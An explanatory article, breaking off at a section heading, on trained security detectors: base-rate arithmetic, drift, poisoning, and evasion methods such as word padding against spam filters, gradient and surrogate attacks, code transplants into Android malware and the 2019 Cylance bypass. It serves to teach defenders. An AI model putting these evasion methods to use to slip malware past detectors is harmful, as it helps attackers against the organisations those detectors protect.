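# Machine-Learning Detectors and Attackers Who Adapt: Why Unknown Exploits Are Hard to Rule Out, and Whether to Publish the Code

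## How a trained detector works and what its accuracy figures mean

Security monitoring is the routine inspection of computer activity for signs of attack or fraud. Organisations inspect incoming files and email, network traffic and, in banks and shops, customer payments. Nobody could do this by hand. In 2025 Microsoft reported blocking 4.5 million new malicious files every day (Saul, Chia and colleagues, *Trident*, 2026). Software therefore does the first sorting, and more and more of it consists of detectors, which are models trained on examples to score each file, message or connection and flag the ones that look malicious.

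Attackers have good reason to study these detectors and change the malicious files they send. This has led to two disputes, over whether a defender can ever list the ways past a detector or rule them out in advance, and over whether publishing a detector's code helps defenders or attackers more. Both depend on what a detector computes and what its accuracy figures measure.

### Signatures and trained detectors

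The older tool is the signature, a short sequence of bytes that occurs in a known piece of malware (software written to do harm) and nowhere else. An analyst finds the sequence and sets the scanner to block every file containing it. Hand-written rules apply the same idea to records of activity. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) gives an example from Sigma, a public format for such rules. The rule raises an alert whenever someone runs certutil, a standard Windows tool, with the option that encodes a file as text, because that step can help an intruder smuggle data out. Signatures and rules are exact, so anyone can read what they match, but an attacker can escape them by avoiding the match.

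A trained detector scores files with a model instead of checking them against a list of signatures. Its makers collect many files already labelled malicious or harmless, and a training algorithm adjusts the model until its scores separate the two groups. This approach is attractive because, as Hoffman explains in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense* (2021), patterns common to many malicious files should also appear in files that no analyst has examined, for which no signature can exist yet. The drawback is that nobody chooses the patterns, so training picks up any correlation that separates the examples, including accidental ones. Saul and colleagues cite a collection of malware recordings in which the word "Spotify" appeared in 3% of all samples and only in malicious ones. A model trained on that collection could learn to treat the word as evidence that a sample is malicious.

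### From a file to an alert

When a Windows program arrives as an email attachment, software first has to turn it into numbers. *Machine Learning (In) Security* (Ceschin, Botacin et al., 2024) divides this work into two steps. An extractor pulls readable facts from the raw file, such as the entries in its header, then converts them into features, the measured properties on which the model bases its score. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak et al., 2025), a public collection of 3.2 million labelled files, comes with a feature set of 2,568 numbers per file. These include the file's size, how often each byte value occurs, the presence of 76 strings or string patterns, details of any digital signature, and 88 entries for errors and warnings that arose when software tried to read the file.

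These numbers don't describe what the program does when it runs. To find out, a defender can run it in a sandbox, an isolated machine that logs behaviour. This can take five minutes or more per file, and some malware checks for a sandbox and stays idle inside one, so many detectors rely on static features, which are faster to compute.

The model turns the row of numbers into a single score, and the defender compares it with a threshold. Saul and colleagues trained one such model on files from 2019 and set the threshold so that only 0.1% of the harmless files in a separate validation set would raise an alarm. The threshold was 0.983 on a scale from 0 (certainly harmless) to 1 (certainly malicious). One malicious file, from a family that first appeared four months after training, scored 0.36, so it raised no alarm.

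When a file scores above the threshold, the system raises an alert and may then block the file or queue it for a human analyst. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Adversarial Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity*, David Martinez of MIT Lincoln Laboratory said that, as a rule of thumb, the machine can decide when its confidence is high and a mistake would do little harm, as with spam. He said a person should decide when confidence is low and the stakes are high.

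### Why most alerts are false

Three rates describe how a detector performs in use. The detection rate is the share of malicious inputs it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs it flags. Testers can measure both in a laboratory, using files already known to be malicious or harmless. The base rate is the share of all inputs that are malicious. It depends on where the detector runs, so testers can't determine it by testing the detector in a laboratory.

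Take a network with 10 million events a day, 100 of them malicious, and a detector with a 99% detection rate and a 0.1% false-positive rate. One day's results look like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless | about 10,000 | about 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |

About one alert in a hundred is real. The general formula comes from Bayes' theorem. With base rate *b*, detection rate *d* and false-positive rate *f*,

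share of alerts that are real = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

Here *b* is 0.00001, so even a tiny *f*, applied to nearly all the traffic, produces far more false alerts than true ones. At five minutes per alert, reviewing the day's alerts would take about 105 analysts a full eight-hour shift.

Overall accuracy doesn't show any of this. The detector in the example gives the right verdict on 99.9% of events, but a detector that never flagged anything would be right on 99.999%. *Reconstructing False Alarm and Detection Rates in Quantum Machine Learning* (2026) argues that any useful comparison of intrusion detectors must use detection and false alarm rates that come from the same detector, decision rule and test data.

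*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) is the classic statement of the problem for intrusion detection. Axelsson imagined a small installation producing a million log records a day, with two intrusions that each leave traces in ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, about 2% would be real, and Axelsson expected the person on duty to stop reacting to them. Axelsson acknowledges that the inputs were assumptions, but the conclusion does not depend on their exact values. In the 10-million-event example, raising the detection rate to 100% would add one true alert a day, while cutting the false-positive rate tenfold would remove 9,000 false ones.

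Measurements from a working operations centre look, if anything, worse. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed four years of network alerts at a US supercomputing centre with a nine-person security team. Between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts arrived each day, and 0.01% of them were connected to a successful attack. These alerts came from rules rather than a trained model, on an unusually open research network, so the figures don't transfer directly. But they show that an accurate alert can still waste an analyst's time, which the arithmetic leaves out. About 49% of the alerts correctly matched activity that had a legitimate business reason, and at least another 27% concerned attacks that had failed. Even at this volume, the network alerts could not have revealed 4 of the 11 successful attacks that the security team investigated in that period.

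Reviewers also seem to become less accurate when real threats are rare. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) describes a 2012 study by Dutt and colleagues in which some participants practised on a set with 52% real threats and others on a set with 12%. Both groups were then tested on the same alarms, and the group that had practised on the 52% set caught more threats and raised fewer false alarms.

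### The room that a high threshold leaves

A defender with too many false alarms can raise the threshold, but the detector will then miss more attacks. The detection rate and the false-positive rate are both 100% if the detector flags everything and both zero if it flags nothing, and every useful setting lies between these extremes. The benchmark model that Joyce and colleagues trained on their collection caught 94.48% of malicious files at a false-positive rate of 1%. On the example network, that setting would mean 100,000 false alerts a day. They note that many malware-detection tasks require false-positive rates below 0.1%.

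Better models reduce false alerts, but false alerts can still far outnumber true ones. When Saul and colleagues gave sandbox reports to Google's language model Gemini 3 Pro and asked for a verdict, it caught 96.2% of the malware but also flagged 8.8% of the harmless files. They judged that rate unusable because harmless files greatly outnumber malicious ones. Their full system, which takes a vote between a conventional model, a set of behaviour rules and the language model, caught 96.4% of the malware and flagged 0.03% of the harmless files. On the example network, it would still produce about 3,000 false alerts a day alongside 96 true ones.

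A high alarm threshold makes evasion easier. With a threshold of 0.983, a malicious file that scores 0.97 still gets through, even though that score is very suspicious. An attacker whose file starts at 0.99 therefore needs to lower its score only slightly.

Analysts who write rules by hand respond to the same pressure by adding exceptions. In nine years of revisions to the public Sigma collection, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran counted 1,642 additions of exceptions and 304 removals, and they estimate that 86.7% of exceptions remain in force after three years. Each exception made sense when an analyst wrote it, but an ordinary program without special privileges could satisfy 64.1% of those that refer to a file's name or location just by using the right filename.

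### What a test score takes for granted

A detection rate of 99% is a detector's result on one set of test files. The rate carries over to next month's files only if they resemble the test files or, in statistical terms, if both sets come from the same probability distribution. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) calls this assumption the basic principle of machine learning. The assumption fails in security because inputs in general change over time and because attackers alter particular inputs to get past the detector.

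Change over time is called drift. Harmless software moves to new tools and libraries, old malware families put out new versions, and new families appear. Mail changes even faster: Ceschin and colleagues cite a figure that 68% of the phishing messages Gmail blocks differ from one day to the next. A detector's error rate can stay low for months and then rise suddenly. The 2019 model that Saul and colleagues tested missed 3.6% of files from familiar families in its first month of testing. Its miss rate stayed below 5% for nine months, then jumped to 11%, and was 15% by September 2020. Losses grow over longer gaps. *Moirae* (2026) reports that an Android detector trained on apps from 2011 to 2016 fell from 92.46% accuracy on apps from 2017 to 61.50% on apps from 2021.

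The time between training and testing therefore matters a good deal in interpreting a published score. The benchmark model did well on the test files in *EMBER2024*, but these date from the twelve weeks after the training files, so the result is evidence only about that period. Some older evaluations ignored dates, so a model could train on files newer than the ones it was tested on. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) cites earlier work, known as TESSERACT, which found that this kind of bias inflates the results of Android detectors. The usual way to keep a detector current is to retrain it on new files, but someone must first establish which of them are malicious. Joyce and colleagues waited at least 30 days before accepting antivirus verdicts as labels.

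Attackers cause much of the drift by rewriting their tools, which they do for many reasons. Only some of these changes are deliberate evasion, in which someone alters a particular input because a detector would otherwise flag it. *EMBER2024* suggests how far ordinary scores can mislead about evasion. It includes 6,315 malicious files that about 70 antivirus products all missed at first. Joyce and colleagues scored their model by combining its detection rate with the share of its alerts that were real, across all thresholds, with 1 as the best possible score. The model scored 0.997 on the ordinary test files and 0.572 on the files the antivirus products had missed. Part of the drop is arithmetic, because the evasive files were far scarcer among the harmless ones. But scarcity can't explain all of it, since the model scored 0.899 on a still smaller set of files from families new to it, mixed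 with the same harmless files. The collection does not record which evasive files their makers designed to beat a detector and which were merely unusual.

A detector can keep up with drift and still be fooled by files deliberately changed to evade it. In a three-year test, *REPLICANT* (2026) found that retraining on newly labelled files did most to preserve a detector's ordinary performance, yet attacks made with full knowledge of the model still succeeded 98.2% of the time. Adversarial training, which trains the detector on attacks generated against it, stopped nearly all the attacks but did little about drift. The paper's proposed combined scheme kept most of both benefits, although the attacks in the test were not adapted to each updated model.

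### Evasion, poisoning and extraction

Evasion means changing a malicious input so that it still does its harm but no longer raises an alarm. The attacker does not change the detector. Both disputes are about this form of attack. The standard taxonomy from NIST (2025), the US standards agency, often lists two other kinds of attack beside it.

Poisoning corrupts the training data, so the detector is already damaged when training ends. NIST dates the first such attacks to 2006, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms, and 2008, against a spam filter. Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, tested poisoning on SpamBayes, a filter that learns from its user's mail. The attack messages contained long lists of ordinary words. Once the filter had trained on these messages as spam, it treated those words as evidence of spam in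 legitimate mail too. An attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages (101 messages) could make the filter unusable.

Extraction copies a model, or parts of it, by sending it inputs and collecting its outputs. This doesn't get anything past the detector by itself, but an attacker can use the copy to practice evading the original.

Attackers also differ in what they know. An attacker with white-box access has the model's internals and, under NIST's strict definition, the training data too. Few real attackers have this much access, but researchers assume it to test a detector against the worst case. An attacker with black-box access sees only the model's answers to chosen inputs, sometimes a full score and sometimes just a verdict. A spammer who mails a test account and checks the junk folder, for example, sees only a verdict. NIST calls the cases in between gray-box. An attacker might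 know which features the model uses, for instance, but not the numerical weights it learned in training. Publishing a detector's code without its trained weights or training data gives every attacker at least some gray-box knowledge, and much of the argument over publication is about how much that helps them.

Early examples of evasion come from mail filters. A simple word-based filter of the early 2000s gave each word a weight and added up the weights in a message. Suppose "prize" counts 3, "claim" counts 2 and "meeting" counts minus 1, and the filter flags any total above 4. A message with "prize" and "claim" scores 5 and goes to the junk folder. With "meeting" added twice at the bottom, it scores 3 and reaches the inbox with its offer unchanged. At a spam conference at MIT in January 2004, John Graham-Cumming showed that a second trained filter could work out automatically which words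 to add. According to NIST, Dalvi and colleagues, and also Lowd and Meek, demonstrated the weakness around the same time for linear filters, which add up weights in this way. In 2013 two groups, led by Biggio and Szegedy, independently published methods that use a model's own mathematics to calculate which changes to an input will alter its classification. These methods also worked on neural networks, although some researchers had hoped that more complex models would resist such attacks.

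## How attackers adapt to a trained detector

An attacker who wants to get a malicious file past a detector usually starts with a working file that the detector flags. The attacker changes something in it, checks that the new version still does its harm, finds out or predicts how the detector will score it, and keeps the change if the score has gone down. The attacker repeats this until the file passes. The spammer who added "meeting" twice to get under a filter's threshold went through two rounds of this. Against a malware detector, software searches for the changes and may have thousands of possible edits to choose from.

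Two steps in the loop take effort, because changing a program may break it and an attacker often has no easy way to learn the detector's score. Attacks differ mainly in how they deal with these two problems.

### Evasion as an optimisation problem

Researchers write the search as an optimisation problem. Call the original file *z*, a sequence of edits *T*, the feature extractor *φ*, and the detector's score *s*. The attacker then tries to

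minimise *s*(*φ*(*T*(*z*))) over all edits *T* that the attacker can make and that leave the file's function intact.

The attacker can stop well before reaching the minimum score, because any score at or below the threshold gets the file through. But *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) points out that a defender can lower the threshold slightly and catch a file that only just passed. A careful attacker therefore pushes the score further below the threshold.

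*Phantomware* (Rullo, 2026) considers defenders who run such searches themselves to produce extra training examples. A search may not yield even one undetected file, because the detector may flag every version that still works.

### A toy filter

Suppose the earlier mail filter now flags any score above 5. It still counts "prize" as 3, "claim" as 2 and "meeting" as −1, but it also counts "urgent" as 2 and "agenda" and "regards" as −1 each. A fraudulent message with "prize", "claim" and "urgent" scores 7. The spammer adds "meeting", "agenda" and "regards", which are common in office mail, one at a time.

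| Words added | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| none | 7 | flagged |
| "meeting" | 6 | flagged |
| "meeting", "agenda" | 5 | passes, with no margin |
| "meeting", "agenda", "regards" | 4 | passes |

In a linear filter like this one, a word changes the score by the same amount whatever else the message contains. The spammer only has to find the words with the most negative weights and add them until they cover the gap between the score and the threshold, which here is 2. In more complex models, the effect of one feature depends on the others, so the attacker has to check again after each change which features lower the score.

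The negative weights come from the way the filter learns. In naive Bayes, a common type of spam filter, a word's weight is essentially the logarithm of a ratio, the share of spam containing the word divided by the share of legitimate mail containing it. A word found in 1% of spam and 2.7% of legitimate mail gets a weight of about −1. Because the weights depend only on these frequencies, they reflect what correlates with harm rather than what causes it. "Agenda" is more common in harmless mail, but a spammer can add it to a message without changing the fraud. If the filter had scored only what the fraud needs, such as the request for money, the spammer could not have lowered the score without weakening the fraud.

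Malware detectors also depend on correlates of malicious behaviour. Mohammed and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond the Wrapper*, approximated a malware classifier with a readable decision tree, then looked up the tree's most important features in the files. About 85% to 90% of these features reflected packing, file metadata or fragments of text rather than malicious behaviour. Packing means compressing or encrypting a program, which software companies do to protect their code and malware authors do to hide theirs. The data explains part of the result. The main collection contained no unpacked malware, so when all the harmless training files were unpacked, the model could have separated the two groups by packing alone. But such artefacts also dominated when every file in the training set was packed. The method identifies features that track the model's verdicts, which is weaker evidence that the model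 relies on them than changing a feature and seeing the verdict change.

Perasso, Lozza and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection*, found something similar in two neural networks that read a file's raw bytes. On a small dataset, both relied heavily on the empty space a compiler leaves in a program, which made the compiled code less important to the verdict.

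### What guides the search, and what it costs

An attacker who has the model's internals can calculate how a change will affect the detector's score before making it. To do this, the attacker computes the gradient, a list of how fast the score rises or falls as each feature changes. The gradient of a linear filter is its list of weights, while a neural network's has to be worked out layer by layer.

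With this guidance, an attacker may need very few edits. In *DroidBreaker*, Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) attacked a 10,000-feature version of Drebin, a widely studied linear detector for Android apps, and had to change one feature on average. A hardened version of Drebin, which spreads its weights more evenly so that no single feature counts for much, required 6.2 changes on average. The attack got past both detectors every time.

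How hard it is to obtain a detector's internals depends on where the detector runs. *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues, 2021) considers an intruder who has taken over an ordinary computer on an organisation's network. The detector runs on one of the best-protected machines there, and if a vendor supplied it, its code may be unreadable even to someone who reaches that machine. An intruder who took control of the machine would have simpler ways to avoid detection than calculating gradients. Antivirus software is more exposed because it runs on the customer's own computer, so an attacker can obtain a copy and take it apart.

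An attacker who can't see inside a detector can still submit different versions of an attack and see which ones get through. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how much this feedback helps. They trained two filters on about half a million messages labelled by Hotmail users, then counted how many words a spammer would have to add to a message to get half of the blocked spam through. Without feedback, adding random dictionary words made spam easier to detect, because so much spam already contained them. Adding common English words worked, but took between 845 and 2,110 words. Choosing words that are common in ordinary English but rare in spam reduced this to fewer than 150 with the best source text. A spammer who could send test messages to the filter needed only 30.

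Lowd and Meek also found that the more accurate of the two filters was not the safer one. It missed 31% less spam, but it gave some words much more strongly negative weights, and those are the words a spammer wants to find. Both filters wrongly flagged 10% of legitimate mail in these tests, far more than a mail provider would accept, although some of those errors came from users mislabelling mail. In a brief trial with that rate at 5%, the filters were easier to evade. In preliminary results, retraining the filters often helped.

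Recent attacks on Android detectors also need few queries. Within ten queries per app, Scano and colleagues got an average of 96% of malicious apps past four detectors, and 85% past three detectors on a newer set of apps. Their attacker saw the detector's score after each query, so even a failed attempt showed whether a change had helped. *REPLICANT* trained its attack on a stand-in model and then gave the attacker only the target detector's verdicts, but still reached an average success rate of 78.8% across seven detectors.

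A security system may slow down or suspend an account when it flags the account's queries, so the total number of queries is a poor measure of how hard an attack is to carry out. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) found that existing attacks that rely on verdicts alone sent many queries that a system would flag. Its improved versions of these attacks cut the number of flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3, in some cases only by sending far more queries in total. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) objects that the improved attacks still raise a few hundred alarms, which is plenty to alert a defender. The Android results suggest that attackers can evade some malware detectors with far fewer alarms, at least when they can see the detector's scores.

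An intruder on a network may not be able to tell whether the detector has flagged their traffic. Apruzzese and colleagues note that alerts go to the administrators' console, where the intruder can't see them. If the detector automatically blocks what it flags, the intruder can infer its decisions from which connections get through, but only if they know that this detector is doing the blocking. Each test also sends suspicious traffic past the organisation's other defences. Spreading the tests out makes them less conspicuous but can take days or weeks, which gives the defender more time to notice other signs of the intrusion.

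An attacker can avoid all this by practising in private, for example by buying the same commercial product and querying it without limits on a separate machine. For a network detector, Apruzzese and colleagues think only skilled and highly motivated attackers would do this, since they would have to learn which product the target uses, pay for it and imitate the target's network.

The other way is to build or download a surrogate, a stand-in model trained for the same task. The attacker uses the surrogate's internals to work out an evasion against it, then tries the result on the real detector. This depends on transfer, the tendency of an input that fools one model to fool another. Transfer happens because two models trained on similar examples tend to pick up similar correlations. A spammer's own filter, trained on different mail, might give "meeting" a weight of −0.8 and "regards" −1.3.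 Both weights differ from the toy filter's, but the spammer would still add the right words. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) identifies the target's inherent vulnerability and the surrogate's complexity as the two main influences on whether an attack transfers.

Practising on a surrogate raises no alarms, but the attacker can't be sure an attack will work until trying it on the real detector. The surrogate must also measure roughly the same features as that detector. Apruzzese and colleagues think a competent attacker can guess some of a network detector's features, because such detectors all summarise the same kind of traffic. Surrogates and queries work well together. The attack in *REPLICANT* learns from a surrogate which edits tend to help and when a file is worth submitting, then uses its few queries to the real detector on promising versions.

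### The 2013 test on PDF files

Biggio and colleagues combined several of these ideas in an early test on malicious PDF files. Their detectors counted how often each of about 100 structural keywords appeared in a file. They split a collection of 500 malicious and 500 harmless files into training and test halves five times and averaged the results. They set each detector to flag 0.5% of harmless files.

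The simulated attacker could add keywords but not remove any, because appending objects to a PDF is easy, whereas removing them tends to corrupt the file. Biggio and colleagues allowed up to 50 additions and recorded what share of malicious files each detector missed as the number rose. They tested linear models, support vector machines with a radial kernel (which can have curved decision boundaries) and small neural networks.

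An attacker with full knowledge of the model got nearly every file past the linear detector by adding 5 to 10 keywords. The curved-boundary model was harder to evade. The neural networks at first seemed much more robust because of a weakness in the attack. For most malicious files, the network's score was almost flat, so the gradient was too close to zero to show the attacker which changes would lower the score.

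Biggio and colleagues then changed what the attacker was minimising. The new objective was the detector's score minus a term that grows as the file comes to resemble known harmless files:

minimise *s*(*x*) − *λ* · (similarity of *x* to known harmless files),

where *x* is the file's row of features and *λ* sets how much resemblance counts. On the flat stretches the second term still pointed towards the harmless files, and the neural networks became much easier to evade. Against the linear model the same term slowed the attack down, because the attacker already had a direct route and the resemblance pulled away from it. An apparently robust detector may therefore only have met a search that doesn't suit it.

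They also tested an attacker who knew the features and the type of model but had neither the trained model nor its training data. This attacker trained a surrogate on 100 files, a fifth as many as the detector was trained on, and labelled them with the detector's verdicts. Without the resemblance term, the attack succeeded only slightly less often than with full knowledge. Training the surrogate on the true labels worked about as well, so the attacker hardly needed access to the detector.

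The surrogate's files and the detector's came from the same small laboratory collection, which makes the attack more likely to transfer. The attack also changed keyword counts rather than actual documents. Biggio and colleagues considered this a minor limitation because an attacker can easily edit a PDF to match the chosen counts, but they warned that other kinds of features are much harder to turn back into a working file.

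### Programs have to keep working

Much of the research on fooling trained models uses images. An attacker can change any pixel independently of the others, and the result is still an image. With software, if the gradient indicates that a feature should change from 0 to 1, the attacker needs an edit that makes this change and leaves the program able to run.

Researchers therefore distinguish the feature space, the set of possible rows of numbers, from the problem space, the set of actual files, messages or connections. It is easy to compute a file's features but often impossible to reconstruct a file from them, because many different files share the same features and some rows of numbers describe no possible file. Apruzzese and colleagues give the example of a row that describes a network packet larger than the 64-kilobyte limit. An attacker can lengthen a connection in the feature space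 by changing one number, but lengthening the actual connection requires changing how the malware communicates. Attackers who want a working result try edits to the actual file, message or connection and check how each one changes the features.

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, set out four conditions for such an attack:

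- The attacker can actually make the edits. Adding to a program, for instance, is often possible where removing something would break it.
- The program keeps its function. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so in practice this means passing a set of tests.
- The result looks plausible to a person who inspects it.
- The edits survive routine clean-up. If a defender strips out unused code before scoring a file, padding made of unused code achieves nothing.

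Satisfying these conditions often changes features that the attacker didn't mean to touch, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. Suppose the spammer facing the toy filter can add only whole sentences, and the one natural sentence with "meeting" in it also contains "offer". The +1 for "offer" cancels the −1 for "meeting", so adding the sentence doesn't lower the score. In software, a borrowed piece of code comes with everything it needs to compile, and the attacker often can't work out the total effect in advance. The features of the edited file are *x* + *δ* + *η*, where *x* is the original row, *δ* the intended change and *η* the side effects, which may lower or raise the score.

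Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a real attack is possible only if some permitted change to the feature values would evade the detector. They also prove that, when such a change exists, a real attack exists if the attacker has edits that can produce every permitted feature change exactly. Image attackers come close to meeting this second condition, but malware authors seldom do. When only the first condition holds, the attacker has to search for an attack, either by following the gradient as closely as the available edits allow or by trying random edits and building on those that help.

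Pierazzi and colleagues then tested an attack against Drebin and its hardened version, using about 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018. The attack inserted code from harmless apps into malicious ones, behind conditions that prevent the inserted code from running. It took a few minutes per app, and every modified app got past the detector, excluding cases where the code-transfer software crashed. The researchers checked that the modified apps would install and start, but relied on the attack's design to preserve the malicious behaviour.

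Scano and colleagues later repeated this attack with stricter checks. The original code built only 4 of 100 apps against the standard detector and none against the hardened one. They traced this failure to an incompatibility between two software components. The four apps that did build could be installed but didn't run properly. After two repairs to the attack code, all of the apps built and ran without crashing. Scano and colleagues then compared each app's calls to the operating system before and after the changes. In their results table, 32 of the 50 apps they checked still made their original calls, but the accompanying text gives the number as 38.

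This test is demanding, since an app that skips a few calls may still do harm. Scano and colleagues estimate that counting only apps that still behave as before lowers a rival attack's success rate against Drebin after 40 queries from 84% to 48%, so some published results are inflated. Their own attack makes fewer and smaller edits, and 46 of 50 altered apps passed the same check. In their tests with full knowledge of the model, it needed no more feature changes than an idealised attack that rewrites the feature values directly. The need to keep a program working therefore defeats careless attacks but doesn't protect the detector from a careful attacker.

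The attack also had some effect on commercial scanners. When Scano and colleagues submitted 100 malicious apps to a service that runs about 70 antivirus products, an average of 27% of the products detected the originals and 13% detected the altered versions. Signing the apps again without changing their code lowered the figure to 22%, so the search caused only part of the drop.

### The Cylance case

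In July 2019 two researchers at the Australian firm Skylight Cyber, Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini, published a way to evade Cylance PROTECT, a commercial antivirus product built around a neural network. They had found that the model relied heavily on certain text, including some from a popular video game they didn't name. When they added such text to the end of a malicious file, the file still worked and the model usually classified it as harmless.

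SC Media's *Researchers bypass Cylance's AI-based AV solution by masking malware with video game* attributes the bias to Cylance's decision to exempt some of the game's files, perhaps because the detector kept flagging them by mistake. The product scored files from −1,000 (most malicious) to +1,000 (most harmless), and masking raised one well-known malicious tool's score from −852 to +999. Cylance's model was far more complex than the toy filter, but it had the same weakness, because anyone could add features to a file that counted strongly towards a harmless verdict.

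Ashkenazy said in SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* that the work took about a week, including the write-up. The researchers chose Cylance partly because its product was easy to download, and they had tried and failed to get a competitor's. Once they had a copy, they could take it apart and study how it scored files. They did not contact Cylance before publishing because they did not consider the bypass a software vulnerability.

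Skylight and Cylance disagreed about how well the technique worked. Skylight reported success with all of the ten most prominent malicious programs of May 2019 and with close to 90% of a larger set of 384. The CERT Coordination Center, a group at Carnegie Mellon University that publishes warnings about software flaws, gives the reported rate as about 85% and Cylance's own figure from internal tests as 50% in its vulnerability note, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019). Cylance rejected the description "universal bypass" and said the technique got past one component of the product in certain circumstances. The difference matters little for judging the danger, because even at a 50% success rate an attacker with a few malicious programs to choose from would soon find one that passes. The CERT Coordination Center concluded that an attacker would need little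 effort at either rate. Even an unskilled attacker could use the technique, since it didn't require rewriting the malware.

Cylance learned of the problem on 18 July, the day Skylight published it, and began distributing a fix automatically on 21 July. The company added checks for tampering to the part of the product that reads files, altered the model to detect when some features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The CERT Coordination Center expected these changes to stop the published version of the attack and make similar ones harder to find.

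The center did not expect the underlying problem to be easy to solve. Trained models often rely too much on particular details, and removing the worst features leaves others. The center judged that the remaining ones "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering". It inferred this from other fields, such as face recognition, where researchers had repeatedly fooled neural networks with a similar structure. It knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files limits attackers more than the structure of images does. It also thought that Skylight's method for finding influential features would probably work on other vendors' products. Because it was unclear whether the patch covered every similar method, the center advised customers to add a separate layer of detection, for example at the mail server, and told vendors to keep using signatures and rules alongside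 their trained models.

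## The view that exploits cannot be listed in advance

After Cylance patched its product, the CERT Coordination Center still expected attackers to find other features to tamper with. On one view, nobody can list in advance every change that would get a malicious input past any trained detector, so a defender must always assume that unknown exploits exist. The claim concerns what defenders can know beforehand, so it could be true even of a detector that no attacker ever beats.

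Four arguments support this view, some much stronger than others. They concern the gap between average and worst-case accuracy, the limits of computation, the software that opens files for the detector, and the inventiveness of attackers.

### Average accuracy and the worst case

A test score is an average over the test files. If *L*(*x*) is 1 when the detector gets input *x* wrong and 0 when it gets it right, testers estimate

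expected risk = the average of *L*(*x*) over inputs drawn from the same distribution as the test files.

An attacker is free to send inputs that this distribution would almost never produce. What matters then is

worst-case risk = the largest value of *L*(*x*) over all inputs that an attacker could send,

which is 1 as soon as a single mistake exists. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) points out that a model with low expected risk may still do arbitrarily badly on any given input. Suppose a detector misjudges one in a million of the files in ordinary traffic. That is an excellent average, but an attacker who finds one malicious file that it misses can send that file to every target.

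Ian Goodfellow gives an extreme example in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018). The fast gradient sign method uses the model's gradient to alter an image in one step, with little computation. The altered images take up zero volume in the space of all possible images, so a random sample would practically never include one. Yet most undefended models are very likely to misclassify them, and an attacker can produce them at will.

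Average test performance doesn't guarantee security, even with more tests. *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* (Goodfellow and Papernot, 2017) explains that finding *n* failures shows that at least *n* exist, whereas security requires knowing an upper limit on how many exist.

There are far too many versions of a file to rule out exploits by testing every one. Suppose an attacker can only append 100 bytes to a program, without affecting how well it runs. Each byte has 256 possible values, so there are 256¹⁰⁰ versions, or about 10²⁴¹. Testing a billion versions a second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10²⁷ of them.

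A large number of versions doesn't mean any of them evades the detector. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) addresses this question in an idealised case where the inputs are random strings of *n* bits. If a model is wrong on 1% of such strings and *n* is large, changing at most 2.34√*n* bits can turn 99% of strings into ones the model gets wrong. For a one-megabyte input, that is about 6,600 bits out of 8 million, or less than 0.1%.

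The reason is that random strings resemble one another more than one might expect. For example, a model might err only on the 1% of strings with the most ones. A random string has about *n*/2 ones, with a standard deviation of √*n*/2, so a string needs only about 1.16√*n* more ones than average to be in the top 1%. Flipping that many zeros to ones moves half of all strings into the region where the model errs, and flipping twice as many moves 99% of them there. The theorem implies that no other arrangement of the errors would require many more flips.

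Real files are not random bits, and an attacker who flipped thousands of bits freely would usually break the program. The nearest error might also be a false alarm, which is no use to the attacker. The result can't be used to estimate how many edits a real attack needs, but it shows that a detector with a low error rate can still have an error close to almost every input.

A defender can reply to the counting argument that nobody needs to examine the versions one at a time. A detector that discards appended bytes before scoring a file gives all 10²⁴¹ versions the same score as the original. Many other possible edits are useless to an attacker because they break the program or don't survive clean-up. Verification extends this idea by proving that a model gives the same verdict on every input within a stated set. Mathematicians prove things about infinitely many numbers without listing them,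 so the size of the set is not an obstacle in itself.

Goodfellow and Papernot note that verifying a model requires first defining all the inputs it should classify correctly, and that nobody can imagine every input that will occur naturally in future. Researchers who work on images usually consider only very small changes to the pixels of particular pictures, because people agree that such changes don't alter what a picture shows. The full set of harmless changes is larger and has no simple shape. Deciding which files count as equivalent is even harder with programs, because two files can differ in almost every byte and do the same thing, as packed and unpacked copies of a program do, while changing one byte can alter what a program does.

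The count is still unmanageable when restricted to useful edits. According to *REPLICANT*, the most established way to alter Android malware without breaking it is to transplant pieces of code from harmless apps, as Pierazzi and colleagues did. An attacker who can include or leave out each of 300 such pieces has 2³⁰⁰ combinations to choose from, or about 10⁹⁰.

There are therefore too many cases to test them all, but a proof may still be possible. Its value depends on whether the defender can describe every change an attacker might make.

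### Cohen's proof that no virus detector is perfect

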